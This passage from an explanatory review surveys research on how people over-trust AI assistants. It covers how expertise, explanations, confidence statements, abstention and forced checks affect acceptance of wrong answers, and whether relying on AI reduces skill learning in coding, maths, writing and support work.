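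Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some of the gap reflects help that the second group didn't get. Because the trial had no group without an assistant, it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

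Expertise appeared to protect people from an AI's mistakes in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 623 lay people tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care physicians tried to name a skin condition from a photograph. When a language model explained the AI's answers, wrong answers lowered the lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points and correct ones raised it by 13.4. Wrong answers had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggested that this is because experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

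The comparison between lay people and physicians is weaker than it looks because their starting accuracy was so different. The lay people chose between two options and were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot. The physicians had to come up with the diagnosis themselves, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy by more than about 12 points, even if it had misled them every time.

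Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called people "deferential" if they were wrong on every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential people was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians. But this definition also includes people who would have got those cases wrong without help, so the difference may partly reflect physicians' greater knowledge of dermatology rather than a better ability to resist bad advice.

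### A flaw that experts missed too

All of these participants judged short answers. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a longer task, taken from a real hiring test. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, with an AI agent to help. Ma and colleagues classed eight of them as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported experience and confidence in data science.

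The data did not record who had left. Given the task with no further guidance, the agent invents a substitute for this record and then predicts that substitute from the same information used to create it. For instance, it might count people with long working hours as leavers and then "predict" leaving from working hours. The resulting model appears to be about 90% accurate but can't be used to learn who leaves.

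Fifteen participants managed to build a model, and 11 of them built one with this flaw without noticing it. Those 11 were four of the six experts who had built a model and seven of the nine novices, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the problem.

The experts understood their own work better than the novices did. When asked afterwards what their model predicted and how, they earned 51% of the available points, compared with 22% for the novices. The experts also finished less, because many spent the time exploring the data and questioning the agent. But three experts scored zero, including one who had handed the whole job to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

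When participants later reviewed a flawed analysis without AI, 70% spotted that the analyst had wrongly excluded people who didn't use a certain tool, an error visible in the text. Nobody spotted that the text discussed a negative relationship where the figures showed practically none. They could have found this error only by comparing the text with the figures, and knowing what a correlation is doesn't help reviewers who don't check the figures.

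### Feeling expert, and knowing about AI

Ma and colleagues, like many researchers, had to rely on self-reported expertise, which mixes skill with confidence. The two can have opposite effects. The very experienced radiologists' skill helped them reject wrong suggestions, whereas the quiz teams stuck with wrong answers because they were confident.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) studied confidence more directly in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 knowledge workers who use AI in their jobs. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These are correlations, so they don't show that raising people's confidence in themselves would make them check more.

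The survey can't support that. Respondents described their own past work, and nobody checked whether the AI was right or what they did with its output. People who barely thought about an answer may not remember it accurately. The direction of cause is also unclear, since workers may trust AI most on routine tasks, such as tidying up an email, that need little critical thinking. And critical thinking doesn't guarantee a good decision, because someone can think hard and still overrule a right answer.

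People's accounts of how they work with AI can be quite inaccurate. In a study by Ma and colleagues, participants first rated on a five-point scale how much they normally stay in charge when working with AI, and the researchers later rated their session on the same scale. On average, novices rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers did, while experts' ratings were close to the researchers'. However, the novices were rating their usual work, and the task in the session was unfamiliar to them. Participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results, though their results were no better.

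It is unclear whether knowing about AI helps when knowing the subject doesn't. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026), 36 students on a graduate data science course did their homework with an AI assistant. When the students had plenty of time, their technical experience predicted how well they did, but their familiarity with AI did not. Short demonstrations improved the students' prompts, but the researchers think people need guided practice and feedback to learn to evaluate the output.

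The physicians in Pakistan had all received much more training than a demonstration, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. It shows only that errors still misled people who had it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which a package that included reliability ratings for each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points. As with the quiz teams, knowing which answer to doubt seems more useful than knowing in general that AI makes mistakes.

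### When overruling the assistant pays

An expert who overrules an assistant will sometimes correct an error and sometimes spoil a right answer. Which happens more often depends on how good the assistant is compared with the expert. Let p be the probability that the assistant is right. Let a be the person's chance of ending up right when the assistant is right, and b their chance when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

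pa + (1 − p)b

For Chen and colleagues' tutors, a was about 0.82 and b about 0.30, and for the non-tutors 0.89 and 0.20. The mammogram experiment supplies the same figures for radiologists. Here is how each group would do if those figures stayed the same while the assistant improved:

| | Assistant right 50% of the time | 80% | 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutors | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| Non-tutors | 55% | 75% | 87% |
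| Very experienced radiologists | 64% | 75% | 81% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 50% | 68% | 78% |
| Anyone who accepts everything | 50% | 80% | 97% |

When the assistant is poor, the tutors' scepticism gives them a slight advantage over the non-tutors. Once the assistant is right more than about 58% of the time, the non-tutors do better, because the tutors have fewer errors to catch and are more likely to reject a correct answer.

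The very experienced radiologists outperform their inexperienced colleagues throughout, so expertise doesn't always involve a trade-off. But even they would do better to accept every suggestion if more than about 72% were right. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 49%. The more skilled the user, the more accurate the assistant has to be before the user's corrections do more harm than good.

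In practice the figures would change, because Jones and colleagues found that people tend to follow an assistant more readily once they have seen it be right. The table also gives every mistake equal weight, though a radiologist may reasonably accept several false alarms to avoid missing one cancer.

An assistant can also be more accurate than some members of a profession and less accurate than others. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which an AI model classified skin lesions better than physicians with less than three years' experience, but worse than experts with more than ten. A junior doctor who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would probably do more harm than good, while a senior doctor would probably do better to trust their own judgment. If the next version outperforms the senior doctors too, their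 experience will no longer justify overruling it whenever they disagree.

Outside the laboratory, though, an expert can check a doubtful answer instead of replacing it, just as the borrower can ask the lender. Experts can then use their training to recognize when to check, even if the assistant is better at the calculation.

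## Whether explanations, stated doubt and forced checks reduce over-trust

Most users lack the training an expert uses to decide which answers to check, so supporters of the judgment view want the assistant to help by explaining its answers, stating doubt, declining to answer or making people think before they accept an answer. Researchers have tested all four methods. Most change how many answers people accept, but few make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

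### Explanations

A weak argument can reveal that an answer is wrong to readers who are able to judge the argument. Other readers tend to go by how it sounds, and language models produce fluent arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight hard two-choice questions. They saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came alone, and others with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

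| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. This probably explains why people agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right.

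Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

Sources helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may be because careful people open more links. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate, but an irrelevant or invented source could make a wrong answer more convincing.

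Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. This wouldn't help with the loan payment of $384.73, because an explanation based on payments at the start of the month would contain no contradiction.

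The best design depends on how often the assistant is wrong. At Theta's error rate, people did best with sources alone, getting 52.6% right, compared with 51.5% when they also had explanations. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 97% of the time, they would get about 72% right with sources alone and 78% with sources and explanations. So a reliable assistant should probably explain its answers, even though people will then accept more of its remaining errors.

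Explanations may also help more when they are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The borrower could check a line saying "first payment due today" against the loan agreement in seconds, but a page about how lenders calculate interest would take longer to read and contain nothing to compare with the agreement.

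An assistant could also argue both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged AI answers to science and maths problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
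| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's raw reasoning | 75% | 54% |

Showing people arguments on both sides looks promising, but each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning persuades people without informing them, yet in their own figures, people who saw it accepted more of the right answers but not more of the wrong ones.

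Explanations may mislead experienced people too. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The study suggests that an AI system that explains its reasoning may lead to worse decisions than one that only gives a recommendation.

### Saying how sure it is

If every answer carries the same warning, the warning doesn't help users judge the answer they are reading. Stated doubt is more useful if it is stronger for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

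Suppose 30 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it marks 100 as doubtful, including 20 of the wrong ones. One in five of the doubtful answers is wrong, compared with one in 90 of the rest. A user who carefully checks only the doubtful answers can catch two-thirds of the errors with a tenth of the work of checking everything. But a user who rejects all the doubtful answers will throw away 80 right ones.

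Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy. The scores didn't improve people's decisions, though, because people couldn't tell which of the answers with similar scores were wrong.

An assistant's wording often hides how uncertain its answer is. Palod and colleagues also cite *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), in which Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the probability the model assigned to its answer reduced this overestimate. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab saw a similar problem when people answered college chemistry questions with help from different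 models. People misplaced their trust in models that sounded definite, and the models they found helpful didn't always lead to more correct answers.

A model's estimate of its own reliability can also be wrong. If the model assumes the wrong payment dates, "I am 95% confident" may be justified for the arithmetic but would still mislead the borrower.

Bo and colleagues compared three ways of discouraging over-reliance in an experiment with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. One added a disclaimer to the assistant's advice, one highlighted the uncertain parts, and one left the final answer implicit. All three reduced over-reliance, but they generally didn't make people better at relying on the advice when they should. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice.

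### Declining to answer

An assistant that declines to answer gives the user no wrong answer to accept. If the assistant in the example above declined the 100 doubtful questions, it would withhold 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but probably not for film trivia.

Declining to give advice also affects how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Some got AI advice every time, while others saw "No advice available" for two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. The table shows how often people changed their answer to follow that advice.

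| | Advice every time | No advice on two decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who saw themselves as expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the non-experts could be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, sometimes withholding advice seems to have prevented a loss of interest. Those who got advice every time followed it less and less, and found the tasks more mentally tiring than did those who sometimes got none. People's responses depended on how expert they felt, and their actual accuracy didn't predict them.

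The advice in this experiment was always sound, so the results show that self-rated experts accepted more good advice, but not whether anyone would reject bad advice. If the last two recommendations had been wrong, being as willing to accept them would have hurt these participants. Wolczynski and colleagues also told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but withheld advice at random. An assistant that declines to answer only when it is unsure might lead users to assume that all its other answers are safe.

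### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people and push them to think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. The three forcing functions required people to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Other versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

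When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used versions that forced them to think. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8% with immediate suggestions and 27% with the forcing versions. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time, so the forcing versions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

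Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing versions and 56% without them. Since people did much better with the forcing versions when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse with them when it was right. The forcing versions could therefore lower overall accuracy with an assistant that made fewer errors.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex and, on average, liked them slightly less. The difference in liking was clear only among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also benefited most.

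Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to Sarkar's proposal that assistants should question users. 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before judging a draft, some looked for hidden assumptions in the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

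People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who considered a changed step accepted the most, but neither group differed reliably from people who had no check. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions ranked as the least accurate. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for asking users about assumptions. Participants found the two checks together more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't reliably improve their judgments.

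Forced checks, like the payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment, can make people try harder, but they don't teach a borrower that payment dates matter. They also take time. Suppose a 30-second wait makes people 16 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, the average improvement in the meal experiment. If 30 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people would accept about five fewer wrong answers and spend more than eight hours waiting. At $30 an hour, each error avoided would cost about $52.

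If the software imposed the wait only on the 100 doubtful answers in the earlier example, users would wait 50 minutes in total and accept about three fewer wrong answers, at a cost of about $8 per error prevented. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving the most effective checks for the few decisions they are likely to improve.

### The illusion of understanding

A designer could instead try to teach people enough to judge the answer, but a person who reads a clear explanation may feel competent without becoming so. Psychologists call this the illusion of understanding, and it is stronger for how things work than for facts or procedures. A borrower who has read about interest may think they understand it until they try to build the formula.

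In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 students and recent graduates each used one of four chatbots to learn a concept and solve a logic puzzle. They then rated their own understanding, and a researcher graded their written answers to measure how much they actually understood.

People with a standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average, but earned only 1.90 of 3 marks. People with a version that encouraged self-explanation rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and earned 2.36 marks. The difference in marks could be due to chance. The only clear difference was that people who got guided hints did better on the puzzle than those with the standard chatbot. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether chatbots create a stronger illusion of understanding than textbooks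 do.

*Overconfidence without Understanding* describes a fairer comparison, with 102 university students. Some got explanatory texts by asking a version of ChatGPT, some read the same texts directly, and some got neither. The students predicted how well they could explain four topics, then wrote their explanations and rated them. The ChatGPT group had the largest gap between prediction and later rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than the students who read the texts directly.

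Other evidence conflicts with this. In *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026) had engineering and computer science students learn about wind turbines from either an 18-page document or a conversation with an AI system. The study found at most a weak illusion about what the students remembered, and none about how well they could apply it. Other students, who did a self-explanation exercise before using the AI, were worse at applying what they learned, especially if they had known little about the topic. Making people think first may therefore backfire with novices, perhaps because they start from mistaken ideas.

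The illusion also occurs without AI. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), people who knew least after watching explainer videos overestimated their understanding most. Part of this pattern is statistical, because people who score badly on a test by chance will look overconfident. Difficult exercises after the videos seemed to make people's self-assessments more accurate.

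Knowing more about AI may not stop people from overestimating how well they perform with it. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people who used AI scored about 13 points on average but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

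Overestimating their own understanding may lead people to over-trust the assistant. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated charts that show how AI models reach their outputs. Adding AI-written explanations raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points, and the increase in trust seemed to come from the sense of understanding. These ratings don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

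A lesson could therefore increase over-trust if it comes from the assistant that made the mistake. If the assistant explains the loan formula as if payments were due at the start of the month, the borrower may learn the wrong version and trust the $384.73 figure more. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations of wrong answers made people more confident and less likely to ask questions.

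But reading an explanation is different from practising a skill. A borrower who builds the formula and compares the result with the lender's figure may discover the mistake. The experiments on the illusion compare how much people think they understand with how much they actually understand, so they are not evidence that people who have practised a skill accept more of an assistant's errors.

### Testing a design before release

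Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing over-reliance should be central to developing and deploying language models. A software maker can't judge a design by how helpful users find it, because users may prefer a design that misleads them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people were most likely to find an explanation helpful when it argued only for the answer, and they also accepted the most wrong answers with those explanations. Kim and colleagues recommend testing even the features that worked in their experiment, such as sources, with users before deployment.

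To compare two designs, a company could give people realistic tasks and plant errors in some of the assistant's answers. It would need to record how many right and wrong answers people accept, and how long they take. If it counted only the wrong answers people accept, a design that led them to reject every answer would look like a success. The company could then weight the results by how often its assistant is wrong and how serious each kind of error is.

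To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 47% in the share of errors accepted, such a test would need about 800 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group, eight times as many as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Planting many errors makes it easier to collect that many judgments, but participants who notice them may become more suspicious than ordinary users. A longer trial with rare errors would show whether people keep checking.

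The test should also let people talk to the assistant. Kim and colleagues showed participants one fixed answer per question, so they couldn't get replies to follow-up questions. In a real conversation, the assistant might respond by revealing its mistake or defending it. The company would also need to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

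## Whether people learn less when the assistant does the work

A trainee accountant who asks an assistant for every loan table may never learn to build one, but no experiment has followed people long enough to observe this "never-skilling". Researchers have instead measured how much people learn in a short session with and without an assistant. People learned less with an assistant in most experiments on code, fractions and puzzles, but more in some experiments on writing and unfamiliar topics.

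### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, and one task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. The researchers gave them up to 35 minutes and told them to work as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

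The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so roughly three-quarters of the people without the assistant would have outscored the average person with it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1 in 100 such experiments (p = 0.010).

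The assistant didn't make people significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 people with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The quiz tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind the library, but didn't ask them to write code. Someone supervising code written by AI needs these same skills. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. This is a problem for the judgment view, because it suggests that people who skip the work may also not learn to check it.

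Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
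| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people in the last three rows used the assistant to understand the library as well as to complete the task. Having it write code wasn't harmful in itself, since the two people with the highest average did that too. Unlike the people in the first row, they asked follow-up questions.

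The 12 people in the last three rows, who used the assistant to understand the library, averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Together they averaged 51%, so the group without the assistant must have averaged around 67%. People who used the assistant to understand the library therefore learned about as much as people without it, but not clearly more.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A curious programmer may ask more questions and also learn more from any task. The table therefore can't show that someone who delegates everything would score 86% if they asked a few questions afterwards.

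Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because users of agents don't have to think about what to ask. In two pilot studies they ran on another recruitment platform, about 35% and 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

### Losing the assistant without warning

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In each, some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked without AI throughout. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, leaving participants with three more problems to solve alone. Everyone could skip problems, and nobody's pay depended on getting them right.

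The table shows what happened on the last three problems.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest people from the group without AI but left similar people in the other group.

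In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead used a short pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large (p = 0.019), but it could easily produce the gap in problems skipped (p = 0.24). In the reading experiment both gaps were clear, though the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

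The loss in the second experiment was concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. Afterwards, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it this way. They solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

This is a correlation, which doesn't establish cause. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the assistant at all, and they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access to it. The assistant can't have caused that difference if they didn't use it, so they were presumably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that three easy pretest questions didn't reveal. Similarly, some of the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

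It is also unclear how much of the loss came from learning less. People without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they had more chance to learn. But Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. That would reduce effort rather than skill, and it might wear off by the next day, but the researchers didn't test anyone later.

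### Charging for help

If help displaces practice, a higher penalty for using it should protect learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested this with 124 people who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked alone at the beginning and end. For 20 minutes in between, two groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object, while a third group got no help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

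People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. From the first stage to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap help and no help passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10). By the end, all three groups were about equally accurate, though the cheap-help group took longer on each puzzle.

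After allowing for starting ability, the time people spent thinking before asking predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests they made didn't. An extra minute of working alone, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. People chose when to ask, so this too is a correlation, but it fits the difference between asking for hints and asking for answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

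### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. About half could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of those did. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without help.

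On the first test, students without access to AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access raised scores by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. Cheating may account for up to a third of that gain, because students who had been allowed AI for the essay were more likely to break the rules on the test. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays, written with AI, were only slightly better than the other students', and the difference could be due to chance. The essays they wrote alone a week later were clearer and more relevant to the question.

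Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to separate students who mostly had AI explain things from those who had it do the writing. The second group's essays were much better while they had AI (by 0.54 standard deviations) but no better a week later. Students who had asked for explanations kept most of their gain on the test.

Even the students who had AI do the writing showed no sign of learning less than students without it. Their test scores a week later were 0.19 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI-written essay summarizes the topic, so a student who reads it before handing it in may learn something.

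The length of the session probably helped. Students with AI spent about as long on the assignment as the others, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside the laboratory may use AI to finish sooner and do something else, and so could learn less overall.

### Learning from a good example

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people can learn more with AI while putting in less effort. In one experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as being brief and easy to read. Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly. Others practised alone or not at all. Finally, everyone rewrote another letter without AI.

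People who practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but they wrote better letters afterwards, by 0.38 standard deviations. Their advantage was just as large the next day. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more.

In another experiment, some people just read a letter that the AI had rewritten, without practising. They improved as much as those who practised with the tool, and took over two minutes less. People seem to have learned from the tool by seeing what a good letter looks like.

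The size of the benefit depends on who judges the letters. Lira and colleagues had GPT-4o score how well each letter followed the same five principles the tool applied, so people who copied the tool's style would score well. When human judges chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, they picked those who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

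### Support workers during an outage

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied customer-support staff over months of ordinary work. An AI system suggested replies as they chatted with customers, and access to it raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. Part of this increase could have come from staff copying the suggestions without learning anything.

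NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the system broke down, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who had never used it. The advantage was greater for workers who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

The system had learned from successful conversations, so its suggestions passed on the best workers' methods. Users also had to decide which suggestions to use, following only 38% on average, and could then see how the customer responded. However, the company didn't assign most workers to the system at random, and those who followed it most closely may have been the most eager to learn. *Generative AI at Work* is still the best evidence that people can keep what they learn from an assistant they use every day.

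### Consultants and the "exoskeleton"

People can also do much better work with an assistant without learning anything measurable. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 487 management consultants data science tasks outside their normal skills, each lasting up to 90 minutes. Some had ChatGPT and training in using it, while others had training in using search engines and websites such as Stack Overflow.

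The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, by 49 percentage points on a coding task, 20 on a statistics task and 18 on a prediction task. On the coding task, they did about as well as professional data scientists. Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they have it on.

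The consultants with ChatGPT did no worse than the others on these questions, so the experiment doesn't show that using it reduced their learning. But their work with ChatGPT was no guide to what they could do alone, and a manager who saw only the finished code might wrongly conclude that they had learned to program. The test was also crude, with only five questions, one of which simply asked for the chance of getting three heads in a row.

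Using ChatGPT left the consultants no better able to check its work, and it made them worse at judging what it could do. Afterwards, they were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the other group that it could solve four problems that were beyond it.

### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that practising alone teaches people much more in some tasks than in others, so how much they lose by skipping it also varies. In the cover-letter experiment, people who practised alone did no better the next day than those who hadn't practised, so using the AI tool didn't displace any useful practice. In the puzzle experiment, people who never asked for help went from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects a minute. The programmers without an assistant got error messages and had to work out what had gone wrong.

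People may also learn more when the finished work shows how to do it. Lira and colleagues point out that a good letter illustrates the principles of good writing, whereas the answer to a maths or programming problem often doesn't reveal the steps behind it. Similarly, a support worker can reuse a well-phrased reply with the next customer, but a trainee accountant who is given only the figure $386.66 learns nothing about loans. A working formula in the cell would at least show the trainee the steps, though not the reasons for them.

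The two studies also gave participants different goals. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn about a topic, and gave them a lottery ticket for each right answer on the tests. People who use an assistant at work are usually more like the programmers, because their employer wants the result by a deadline.

The tests also measured different things. Students can learn facts about carbon capture by reading a good explanation, but people probably have to practise finding errors in code. This would explain why asking for explanations helped students learn more than those without AI, but only helped programmers learn about as much as those without it.

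These explanations fit the results, but researchers would need to vary the task, the goal and the type of help within one experiment to test them. Contractor and Reyes combined estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found that AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average. That average doesn't show whether people learn less when an assistant simply answers, because it also covers AI tutors and teacher-led lessons, which are very different. One of the experiments that found a loss involved high-school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot.

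Users can't easily tell whether an assistant is helping or hindering their learning. In the programming experiment, people without the assistant correctly felt that they had learned more, but in the cover-letter experiment, people who practised with AI learned more without reporting that they had. So even on reflection, a trainee may endorse the kind of help that teaches them less.

### What remains after days or weeks

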